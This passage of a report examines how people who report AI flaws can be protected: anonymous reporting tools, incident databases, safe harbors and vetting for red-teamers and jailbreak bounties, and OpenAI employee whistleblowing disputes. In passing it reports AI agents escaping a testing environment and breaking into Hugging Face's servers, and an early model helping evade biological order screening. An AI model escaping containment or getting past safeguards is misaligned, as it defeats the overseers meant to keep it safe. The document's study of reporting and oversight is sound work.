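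That may not be enough, because the rules are often unclear. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they had trouble finding out whether they could stay anonymous, whether they could publish their findings, and which other organisations would see a report. The team concluded that this uncertainty may make researchers hesitate to use the forms. They didn't measure how many reports are never filed as a result, but the inference is reasonable.

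In the first section's model, the employee stays quiet if she thinks her chance of exposure is above about 42%. If she can't tell from a form who will see her name, she may guess 50% and stay quiet when the real chance is 5%. A few clear sentences at the top of the form could prevent this.

### FLARE-AI: write first, then choose the recipients

Longpre and colleagues also built a reporting tool, FLARE-AI, mainly to save people from filling in a separate form for every company that a flaw affects. The tool separates writing a report from sending it, which gives the reporter more control over who learns their name.

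The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the third question stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, since even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The first two answers determine which fields appear next. Up to 30 fields can appear, and six are required.

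An early version of the form required contact details. After hearing that this would discourage anonymous reports, the team made them optional and added an explanation of how they help with follow-up. Reporters can download the finished report as a file without identifying themselves, and by default the server keeps no copy. They can then keep the file, send it privately or choose recipients from a list the tool suggests.

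Because there is no central store of reports, hackers have less to steal than they did from the Korean websites that verified their users. But the tool can't control what happens once the report leaves it. An employee who emails the file reveals her address, and a company that normally requires a name may ignore a report without one.

Some of the most useful details in a report could also identify the reporter. FLARE-AI has an optional field for a session identifier, which lets a developer find the conversation in its logs. With it, the chatbot's developer could see exactly how the parent entered the child's weight. But the identifier might also reveal which account the outside researcher used, and the company could close that account. He would do better to describe the steps that trigger the error and leave the identifier out.

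The paper isn't entirely consistent about whether reporters must identify themselves. Its technical appendix lists a "reporter identifier" among the required parts of a report, although the design makes contact details optional. The identifier might be a random number, but the paper doesn't explain this, and the author field in its sample report contains an email address.

The appendix also describes turning reporter identifiers into one-way hashes, strings of characters that nobody can directly convert back. If the identifiers are email addresses, a company that suspected five employees could still hash their addresses and look for a match, unless the system mixed in a secret that the company didn't have.

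Much of FLARE-AI's system for delivering reports still has to be built. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) called the tool a demo when the team released it in July 2026. People could write and download reports, but the tool delivered them only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them. Otherwise, it listed suggested recipients.

There is also little evidence so far that the tool helps. Security researchers tried early versions by filing reports on flaws they had already found, and the team fixed problems such as confusing terms. These trials were useful for improving the form, but they can't show whether people who would otherwise have stayed silent will use it. The team leaves the effect on reporting rates to future research.

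### Hiding the company's name

Some reporting systems protect an organisation's identity instead of a person's, which companies have good reason to want. McGregor pointed out to the same government workshop that records of accidents help companies to make better products but also bear on their legal liability. The chatbot's developer could help its competitors by telling them about the mix-up between pounds and kilograms, but the parents' lawyers could use the same information against it. Companies find it easier to cooperate on security, where they can present themselves as the victims of an attack.

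Under earlier proposals, companies would report AI incidents to a trusted third party, which would remove their names before sharing the lessons. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, launched a similar scheme called AI Incident Sharing in October 2024 (MITRE, 2024). It is part of a project with more than 15 companies, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and CrowdStrike. Anyone can report an attack or accident involving an AI system. MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership in a trusted group that receives anonymised data about incidents elsewhere.

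Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, describe the aim as a "safe space" for sharing technical data with the sensitive parts removed. Useful data might include which system was affected, who attacked it and how the victim noticed. They compare the initiative to a database that MITRE runs for aviation. (That database is separate from NASA's ASRS.)

According to the FLARE-AI survey, MITRE's form doesn't allow anonymous reports. MITRE can know which organisation sent a report without the other members knowing, so the report is confidential. The form is the longest in the survey, with 53 fields, and a corporate security team is much more likely to finish it than a parent is. As with NASA's receipt, reporters get something in return for giving a name, here a chance to learn what has gone wrong at other companies.

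This arrangement may protect a company's reputation, but it does little to protect an employee's job. If the chatbot employee sent MITRE the manager's message, removing the company's name would hide the main thing she wants people to know, which is who launched a product despite knowing it was faulty. Her employer might also belong to the trusted group, and could recognise its own incident in the anonymised data. The offer of membership assumes that whoever submits an incident does so on behalf of their organisation.

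The AI Incident Database (AIID) does the reverse, naming companies and letting submitters stay anonymous. In 2022 it added a form on which organisations can respond to an incident or report one of their own. A company that uses the form gives up the protection that MITRE offers, but it can explain what it has fixed.

Anonymity for companies makes sense when the purpose of a report is learning, because other developers can test their own chatbots for a reported error without knowing whose product had it first. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes this continuing exchange of safety knowledge from incident reporting, which it defines as formal notice to a government body. A regulator that wants a faulty product repaired has to know which company made it.

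Sundar (2025) announced a follow-on programme to identify emerging security incidents involving AI, but there seem to be no public figures on how many incidents members have exchanged through MITRE. Without these figures, the initiative shows only that companies are willing to be named as supporters of sharing, which is easier than disclosing an embarrassing failure.

### Spam and planted reports

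An open form that doesn't require a name could attract spam, which AI makes easy to produce, and a company's rival might use it to plant a false story about the company's product. The AIID's main defence is human review. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the Responsible AI Collaborative reviews all submitted reports.

The AIID doesn't appear to publish the number of submissions it rejects, so it is hard to tell how many are junk. Its editors had a backlog by 2022, but *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) attributes it to reports that didn't meet the definition of an incident. Many of these described risks that hadn't yet caused harm, and the AIID created a separate category for them, called issues. Requiring names wouldn't have reduced the backlog much, because people can sincerely misunderstand what a database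 collects.

Crude fakes should be quick to reject, because an AIID editor can open a link and see in a minute that the article isn't there. curl's maintainers, by comparison, could spend hours reading code before they were sure that a reported flaw didn't exist. A false story on a real web page is harder to detect. A chatbot can write a convincing local news report, and someone can put it on a website that looks like a newspaper's.

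Atherton and McGregor ask editors to consider whether a source is independent, how close it was to the event and whether it explains where its information came from. Editors who use AI tools must open every source themselves and check quotations and dates against it. If later reporting undermines the central claim, for instance because a forensic report turns out to be forged, they should pause or revise the record. They may have to remove the record from the incident collection if nothing else supports the claim that AI was involved.

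The submitter's name would add little to these checks, because people can forward a fake article without realising it, and someone acting dishonestly can give a false name unless the database checks identity documents. A name would help more in revealing a pattern, such as one person sending ten doubtful stories about the same company, but requiring each person to keep the same username could reveal this just as well.

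The Agent Incident Registry is a newer database. Its *Submit an incident* page, run by the security vendor Enkrypt AI, lets people appear as "Anonymous" in the public record while giving a private address for follow-up questions. Staff must retrieve at least one source and quote a sentence from it that confirms the event. They quarantine anything they can't verify and exclude it from their counts.

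The registry also limits each network to one submission a minute, which prevents bursts but still allows 1,440 reports a day. Requiring a source probably does more to keep junk out of the published records, though staff still have to deal with every submission.

Junk reports could waste more of recipients' time if FLARE-AI's delivery system grows as planned. If someone had a chatbot write a false report and sent it to ten organisations at once, and each spent an hour on it, that one submission would take up ten hours of work. Longpre and colleagues recognise that people could abuse the system without proper access controls. Security researchers also warned them about floods of near-identical reports, and suggested software that detects similar meaning as well as exact copies. The ten organisations would save more time by sharing the result of the first check, which they could do without learning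 who sent the report.

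## Outside red-teamers: account bans, safe harbors and vetting

The outside researcher found the dosing error in the medicines chatbot by sending it thousands of questions. To be useful, his report has to describe what he typed, when, and how often the chatbot got the dose wrong. If the company's terms of use forbid this kind of testing, signing a report with those details means admitting that he broke them.

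Leaving his name off a report may not help an outside red-teamer much. The company can search its logs for the questions in the report, find the account that sent them and look up who pays for it. It may also suspend the account before he has anything to report. He needs the company's permission to test, or at least a promise that it won't punish him.

### Suspensions and legal threats

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues wrote about this problem in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), partly from their own experience as testers. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image generator Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, and Midjourney had suspended the most. They withheld the details of most cases to keep the researchers anonymous, so others can't check or count those cases.

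The case they did describe was already public. The artist Reid Southen, working with Gary Marcus, had found what they called a "visual plagiarism problem" in Midjourney's images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so his losses soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account. A company that charges for access can enforce a ban in ways that curl's maintainers never could.

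The legal threats were less direct. Midjourney warned users in its terms that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". A tester who deliberately reproduces protected images to prove a point might wonder whether this covers him. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model was hacking. Such allegations have some basis in US law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to computers, and part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them over bypassing technical locks on copyrighted work. Still, Longpre and colleagues gave no example of an AI company suing a good-faith tester. As of 2024, the penalty testers had actually faced was suspension.

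They also compared the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their rules, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney seemed to have an appeals process. Some companies had promised not to sue security researchers, but those promises mostly covered traditional problems such as breaking into accounts. They didn't cover getting a model to produce hate speech or jailbreaking it, which means getting it to ignore its safeguards. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

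According to the researchers' informal discussions with colleagues, the uncertainty affected what people tested. Much of the work concentrated on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could download and run without an account that could be banned, and on OpenAI's, where enforcement was often lax. Some people chose tamer subjects than they thought important, or shared their findings only with friends. This evidence is anecdotal and leaves out people who gave up on the research altogether, so the real effect may have been larger.

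### What has changed

OpenAI read an early draft of the 2024 paper and extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", though the paper describes the scope as still somewhat unclear. Over 350 researchers and advocates then signed an open letter asking other companies for similar protection, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recounts.

Companies have also opened more official routes. In March 2026 OpenAI launched a public bounty for safety problems that don't count as security weaknesses (OpenAI, 2026). It excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. If the medicines chatbot were OpenAI's, its confusion of pounds and kilograms might well qualify. It would not qualify for Anthropic's public bounty, which covers infrastructure and code. Anthropic's May 2026 policy excludes jailbreaks,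 harmful content and hallucinations (false statements by the model), but gives an email address for reporting them.

People can still have their accounts suspended even when they are not testing an AI system. According to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher known as @log4j in October 2026 for "cyber abuse". He had been using OpenAI's tools to study the software of his own Samsung television, and he lost access to about $500 of credit. After public complaints, an OpenAI researcher wrote that such blocks were mostly accidental. OpenAI restored the account and apologised eleven days after the ban.

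The handle probably helped get attention, because @log4j had an audience that could embarrass OpenAI and had published an account of the television work two days before the ban. A student with a new account and no followers would have had a harder time being noticed, so an appeals process matters more to unknown testers than to famous ones.

### Removing the penalty instead of hiding the person

A safe harbor works on a different part of the decision from anonymity. In the first section's model, anonymity lowers p, the chance that someone identifies the reporter, while a safe harbor lowers r, the chance of retaliation. An outside tester also risks losing his account before he reports, so his condition for going ahead has an extra term:

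B > e + (s × A) + (p × r × L)

Here s is the chance that the company suspends him during the tests, and A is how much he would lose if it did. Keeping his name off the report changes neither s nor A.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the researcher puts the benefit of testing at 15 points and the effort at 5. He sees a 20% chance of suspension, which would mean a loss of 50 points because his other projects use the same account. If the company knows who he is, he sees a 10% chance of a lawsuit, which would mean a loss of 100. An unsigned report would cut the chance of identification to 30%, since the company may still identify him from its logs. A legal promise would cut the chance of a lawsuit to 1%, and a promise to restore his account quickly would cut the loss from suspension to 5.

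| Invented case | Effort | Suspension | Lawsuit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, no promises | 5 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Anonymous, no promises | 5 | 10 | 3 | 18 |
| Signed, legal promise only | 5 | 10 | 1 | 16 |
| Signed, account promise only | 5 | 1 | 10 | 16 |
| Signed, both promises | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

With a benefit of 15, he tests only if he has both promises. Someone who put the benefit at 17 would need only one, and someone who put it at 20 would test anonymously without either.

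Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules, waive the terms of use that forbid the research, and vouch for the researcher if someone else sued. Under the technical one, it would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal, and reinstate wrongly suspended accounts. In return, researchers would stay within the systems the company had listed, avoid other people's data, report promptly, and usually keep the details private for 90 days.

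With these promises, a company can give up its own right to sue, but it can't protect anyone from prosecution, and in some countries merely asking a model for certain images can be a crime. The company also has to tell researchers from attackers who claim to be researchers. Under the proposal, people would be judged afterwards by their conduct, and anyone who had broken the rules or the law would lose the protection.

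They also suggested a way to vet testers without giving their names to the AI company. A university or non-profit would approve researchers, give them access through its own account, and answer for any misuse. The company could trace a suspicious request to the university but wouldn't have to know which researcher sent it. But the company might work with only a few universities, or leave out those most critical of it.

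### The 2025 proposals

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper, also called for safe harbors and added a proposed system for reporting flaws. Its 34 authors included people from Google, Microsoft, universities and bounty platforms. According to Longpre and Appel's summary in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, the paper asks AI companies to commit not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who have no contract with them, if there is no evidence that the researcher broke the company's rules of engagement. This would put the burden of proof on the company, whereas a policy that leaves the judgment of good faith to the company's "sole discretion" puts it on the researcher.

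Under the proposal, researchers can have both protection and anonymity. Companies should have a reporting page where people can submit flaws anonymously and still take part while the company reproduces and fixes them. An ordinary email address, which is all many companies offer, doesn't do this well. The paper also recommends that reports include how often a flaw appears over relevant prompts. The dosing researcher could give a failure rate for a thousand weights typed in pounds, which the company could check without knowing who he was.

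The paper also proposes a coordination centre that would pass reports to every affected company, since a flaw in one model often exists in others. But a safe harbor from one developer wouldn't protect a researcher from a second company whose product he had tested for the same flaw.

### HackerOne's AI safe harbor

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) turned much of the legal part into a standard text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Organisations that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, to refrain from legal action, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers whom third parties sue over the authorised work. It covers only AI systems the organisation owns or controls, so a hospital that adopted it could authorise tests of its own chatbot but not of another company's underlying model.

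HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* covers research only if it aims to test, investigate or correct a flaw, avoids harm to people, and serves mainly to make the systems safer. Extortion doesn't qualify. Neither the organisation nor the researcher should decide alone what counts as good faith. If they disagree, they should look to common practice in security research, though HackerOne doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute. The organisation can't withdraw the protection retroactively.

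The announcement doesn't mention restoring suspended accounts. The exemptions from terms of service might prevent some suspensions, but automated abuse-detection systems can't distinguish an exempt researcher from other users unless someone has marked the researcher as exempt. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published in the same month, recommends that safe harbors cover suspensions as well as lawsuits, and points out that companies could promise this by contract without waiting for a law.

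It is hard to tell who has adopted the text. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programmes, but an organisation must opt in to the AI one, which adds a badge to its page. The launch announcement names no adopters. It lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but the AI safe harbor field is empty in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy, so Anthropic had apparently not adopted it by then. Anthropic makes its own promise not to take legal action if it decides, in its "sole determination", that the researcher made a good-faith effort. The 2024 paper objected to this kind of clause, although Anthropic now adds that it will generally presume good faith in people who follow its rules.

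HackerOne's text doesn't require researchers to give their legal names. But anyone relying on a safe harbor has to show that they ran the tests, much as a pilot has to produce NASA's receipt, and a handle is enough to do this. Anthropic links testers to their tests from the start by requiring them to open their accounts with a HackerOne forwarding address and attach their handle to each request, which lets it recognise their traffic as research. It promises not to disclose their names without consent unless the law requires it.

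It may have become harder to report to Anthropic completely anonymously. The FLARE-AI survey by Longpre and colleagues listed Anthropic's form as allowing anonymity. Anthropic has since closed its unpaid disclosure programme and directed reporters to its paid bounty, where HackerOne's identity check should apply. The closure notice also links to a direct submission form, which may still accept reports from people without an account.

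### Public contests and private invitations

Competition entrants can report a flaw without confessing to a violation, because the organiser has asked them to break the system. At DEF CON 32, a hacker conference held in 2024, the organisers of a public red-teaming event told entrants what a model was for and what they could test. As Longpre and colleagues describe it, entrants prepared reports with statistics on a dedicated platform, and an independent panel settled disputes. The panel could judge an entry by its statistics, so an unknown amateur had much the same chance as a professor. Testers who disagreed with the developer could also take the dispute to the panel, an option that ordinary bounties rarely offer.

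Gray Swan, a security startup, runs public contests in which people attack AI models under handles. Winners identify themselves to collect their prizes, but other entrants can remain known only by their handles. HackerOne's paid programmes used to work roughly this way.

The rules are much stricter for bounties related to biological weapons, which reward a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on many dangerous questions. In April 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first one. OpenAI invited a vetted list of trusted testers, reviewed new applications, and put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and raised the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and must already have a ChatGPT account.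 A tester whom OpenAI has banned therefore seems unable to apply, even if the ban was for the kind of work the bounty pays for.

Anthropic has also chosen its testers. In 2024, it said a new round of its model safety bounty would start as invite-only, with plans to open it more broadly. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test of a safeguard in which 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) still asked people to apply for invitations based on their experience with red-teaming or jailbreaks, but it did not ask for an affiliation. Anthropic also began accepting reports of dangerous jailbreaks that people had found on public sites, which they could submit without admitting to any testing of their own.

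### When vetting makes sense

The best reason to vet testers is that some findings are dangerous in themselves. Someone who discovers how to get instructions for a biological weapon out of a widely used model could sell the method or use it. Checking testers' identities can't prevent this, but it lets the company exclude people with no plausible reason to take part and gives the others something to lose. Vetting also helps the company find people who can tell whether an alarming answer would work, which takes training that most jailbreakers don't have.

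Trusted testers can also examine things that a company could never give to the public. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's model before its release, including a version without biological safeguards. The testers received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. They found that an early version, with the separate screening system switched off, rarely refused requests to help evade checks meant to catch dangerous biological orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. It released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published a summary on 2 December. The flaw was in a backup layer, since the versions with full safeguards had refused these requests throughout, but it was still better for the public to hear about it after the repair.

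Companies also limit access for reasons other than the danger of the findings. Anthropic's stated reason for using invitations in 2025 was that they let it give timely feedback. The concern is reasonable, as curl's experience shows, but a company could also address it by limiting how many reports each handle may send.

Vetting has two serious drawbacks. It favours people whom the company already knows or whose employers it recognises, while independent testers may have little affiliation to list. The 2024 paper reported that researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI's staff helped them get into its programmes, and that people without connections might never hear back. Vetting can also weaken all the advantages of outside testing described in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The report argues that outside testing is valuable because thousands of people are willing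 to do it, they differ from the developers' own staff, and they have no commercial ties to the company.

It also lets the company choose its critics. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes OpenAI's network of selected red-teamers, in which OpenAI commissions the work and decides who gets it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, covered reports in September that even a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute, would not get to test new models from either company. If the only permitted testers have also signed non-disclosure agreements, a company could learn of an embarrassing flaw, leave it unfixed and tell nobody.

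The case for vetting is strong for a universal jailbreak on biological weapons and weak for most other flaws. Knowing that a chatbot confuses pounds and kilograms wouldn't help anyone do much harm, and it would make parents safer. SecureBio's example also suggests that secrecy can be temporary even for a dangerous subject, since a tester can report privately first and publish a careful summary later. A permanent ban on discussing any finding protects the company's reputation as well as the public, and outsiders can't tell which purpose it is serving.

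### Why some testers want to sign

Credit gives researchers a reason to use their names even when a company would accept a handle. A doctoral student can put a published flaw in a thesis, and a freelance tester can show it to the next client. Anthropic promises in its bounty policy to credit researchers in its public disclosures if they agree, but asks them to wait for written confirmation before telling anyone else about a flaw. It also pays only the first person to report a flaw, so a tester who hesitates over signing may lose the reward to someone else.

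Past testing can lead to more work. Anthropic began its 2025 bounty with people who had joined the previous one, and OpenAI's vetted list presumably favours people with a record. This helps careful testers who sign their work early and makes it harder for newcomers to catch up. Testers can build the same record under a handle within one platform, but a handle is less useful in an application that asks for a name and an employer.

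Non-disclosure agreements take away part of this benefit. Someone who wins OpenAI's biology bounty has given the company their name but can't show other people the finding that earned the money. They may get paid and be invited back, but they would have little to show a university hiring committee.

Southen reported under his own name, lost his account several times, and became a co-author of the 2024 safe harbor paper. The paper also described the suspensions of researchers it did not name. They got no public credit, but avoided a dispute with companies whose models they still needed for their work. With a reliable safe harbor, more of them could have risked being named.

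Contracted red-teamers face a different problem, which is that the company may not hire them again. Nobody will sue them for tests the company ordered, and their access is part of the job. But CyberScoop notes that some members of OpenAI's network may work as little as five to ten hours a year, at the company's discretion. A developer can stop calling a tester who wrote an unwelcome report without suing her or closing her account, and no safe harbor obliges it to rehire her.

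## Employees of AI companies: signed and unsigned warnings

An employee who upsets an AI company may lose a salary, a large stake in the company and any way of seeing whether it fixed the problem, while an outside tester may lose an account or the next contract. Since 2024, people inside the leading AI companies have publicly warned about their employers' work, some under their own names and others anonymously. The best-documented disputes have centred on OpenAI.

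### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems, but have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. They said confidentiality agreements kept staff from disclosing those risks themselves. Ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

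Seven of the thirteen gave their names, and six signed as "Anonymous".

| Signatories | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Still at OpenAI | 0 | 4 |
| Formerly at OpenAI | 5 | 2 |
| Still at Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 |
| Formerly at Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 |

All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, while five of the seven who had left gave theirs. The numbers are small, but if the six anonymous signatories had been chosen at random from those eleven, all four current employees would have been among them only about one time in 22. The obvious explanation is that the current employees could have lost their jobs. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while still working for one of the companies.

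The letter was unlikely to expose its anonymous signatories, because it contains no internal facts, only opinions and demands that any worried employee could have agreed with. They also lost little credibility by withholding their names, since seven colleagues signed by name and three prominent scientists (Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell) endorsed the letter.

The signatories asked companies to stop forbidding or punishing criticism about risks, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also wanted a "verifiably anonymous process" through which staff could raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They accepted that staff should try this process first once it existed, but wanted them to be free to go public until then. They asked companies not to retaliate against anyone who published confidential information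 about risks after other routes had failed.

OpenAI had already announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024. A week before the letter, it announced a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its board members, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. Neither met the letter's main demand. A company hotline doesn't take a concern to a regulator, and "verifiably" presumably meant that employees should be able to check for themselves that nobody could trace them.

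### OpenAI's exit agreements

Two of the anonymous signatories had already left OpenAI. Former employees usually have less to fear from an employer, but OpenAI required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, promising not to criticise the company, if they wanted to keep their vested equity, the stake they had already earned. The Information, a technology news site, mentions the policy in an article on OpenAI's later whistleblowing rules.

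Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement. He was prepared to lose his equity, which The New York Times later put at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. His refusal left him free to talk about the agreement, which those who had signed could not even admit existed.

Vox published the terms in May 2024 while reporting on a wider exodus from OpenAI. At least seven employees who worked on the safety of advanced AI had left since the previous November, according to The Decoder's summary of Vox's reporting. Vox followed up with internal OpenAI documents from sources it didn't name. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Within days, OpenAI dropped the requirement and told former employees that it would generally not hold them to the promises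 they had signed.

Other insiders complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, and asked it to investigate. The Washington Post reported the complaint in July 2024 without naming the insiders. They argued that OpenAI's agreements could also deter staff from taking concerns to federal regulators, and made staff give up their right to a whistleblower's reward. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. OpenAI had changed its exit terms before the Post's report, so the complaint can't have caused the change unless the company knew about it earlier. There seems to be no public record of what the SEC did with the complaint.

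Kokotajlo's refusal therefore had more visible results than the complaint, and had them much faster. His name helped because it gave reporters a specific person to question, with a specific loss. But the unnamed sources who supplied the documents made the story much harder to dispute, and the policy OpenAI was defending looked bad as soon as people heard of it. The complaint sought action from a regulator, which could punish OpenAI or order it to change its contracts, while a newspaper can only embarrass it. The complaint also needed a name less, because the SEC can demand to see the contracts.

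Few people could do what Kokotajlo did. Under the model in the first section, almost anyone who expected to lose most of their wealth by speaking would stay silent. Nobody will know how many of his former colleagues signed because they couldn't afford to refuse.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

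OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but the company didn't disclose what they were.

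The three answered on 8 October with a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave a separate account of each case:

- Korbak said he had made every effort to follow OpenAI's policies, which the company was still writing as the investigation went on. He posted separately that OpenAI had told him, verbally, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
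- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models *monitorable*, meaning that people can still supervise a model by reading its written reasoning. He said that senior managers knew of this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

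They also denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about the technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. They said they didn't know who had. They feared most for the people who remained. If OpenAI could suddenly dismiss staff for conduct that had been normal a month earlier, they wrote, everyone else would have to guess what was allowed.

In October, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. It added that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, which may help explain why the company was so worried about leaks.

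On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman, asking him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI had reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. The lawmakers asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply.

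### Was it retaliation?

Calling the dismissals retaliation requires showing that OpenAI fired the three *because* they had raised concerns or helped outside evaluators. They did safety work and dealt with outsiders, and OpenAI knew this. The reason for the dismissals is disputed, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

Korbak's account is the most suggestive. If OpenAI really told him the problem was how he spoke to METR, his dismissal did concern his contact with an outside investigator. But this is also compatible with OpenAI's version, since an employee can have permission to talk to an auditor and still tell the auditor something he shouldn't. In Wang's case, opening an executive's email has no obvious connection with safety concerns, so OpenAI may have had an ordinary reason for the dismissal or may have been looking for a pretext.

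The disappearing messages also don't show whether these researchers were trying to hide a leak, since people who routinely protect sensitive conversations use them too. The content of the messages could have shown which they were doing, but it was deleted.

OpenAI had fired safety researchers before, dismissing Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Safety researchers often work with outside groups, so even a fairly applied rule would catch more of them than of OpenAI's other staff. That could explain why five such dismissals look like a pattern. A useful comparison would be how OpenAI treated employees who broke the same rules but had never criticised the company. The House members asked, similarly, whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising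 safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

The lawmakers called them "apparent whistleblowers", but they were not typical ones. The three say that they worked within their jobs and released nothing confidential. Their case can't show what happens to an employee who signs a damaging report, and three people at one company are too few to estimate a rate of retaliation.

Even justified dismissals can discourage other people from speaking. In an example with invented figures, an employee is considering raising a concern with her managers in her own name, so she is certain to be identified. She values the benefit of speaking at 30 points, the effort at 5 and the loss of her job at 100. If she sees a 20% chance of retaliation, her expected burden is 25 points, less than the benefit, and she speaks. If three unexplained firings raise her estimate to 30%, the burden rises to 35 and she keeps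 quiet. OpenAI may have had good grounds for each firing, but she doesn't know them.

The researchers' fear of a chilling effect is therefore plausible, though they are hardly neutral witnesses and had already left OpenAI. No one has published a count of the concerns that OpenAI's staff raised before and after the firings. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This would take little effort and is worth doing whoever is right about the dismissals.

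### When the facts give the author away

The anonymous signatories of the Right to Warn letter revealed nothing specific, so they could have been any of hundreds of colleagues. An insider who gives a specific warning lacks this protection. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to the House members' letter, which cites The New York Times. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If either employee had later described this exchange in an unsigned report, the executives would have known whom to suspect.

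They might also have been wrong. Anyone who had heard about the exchange could have passed it on, including one of the executives. An anonymous leak casts suspicion on everyone who knew the secret, especially people who talk to outsiders as part of their job. If the three researchers are telling the truth about the article on Astra, they had to deny a leak they had nothing to do with because the actual source stayed anonymous.

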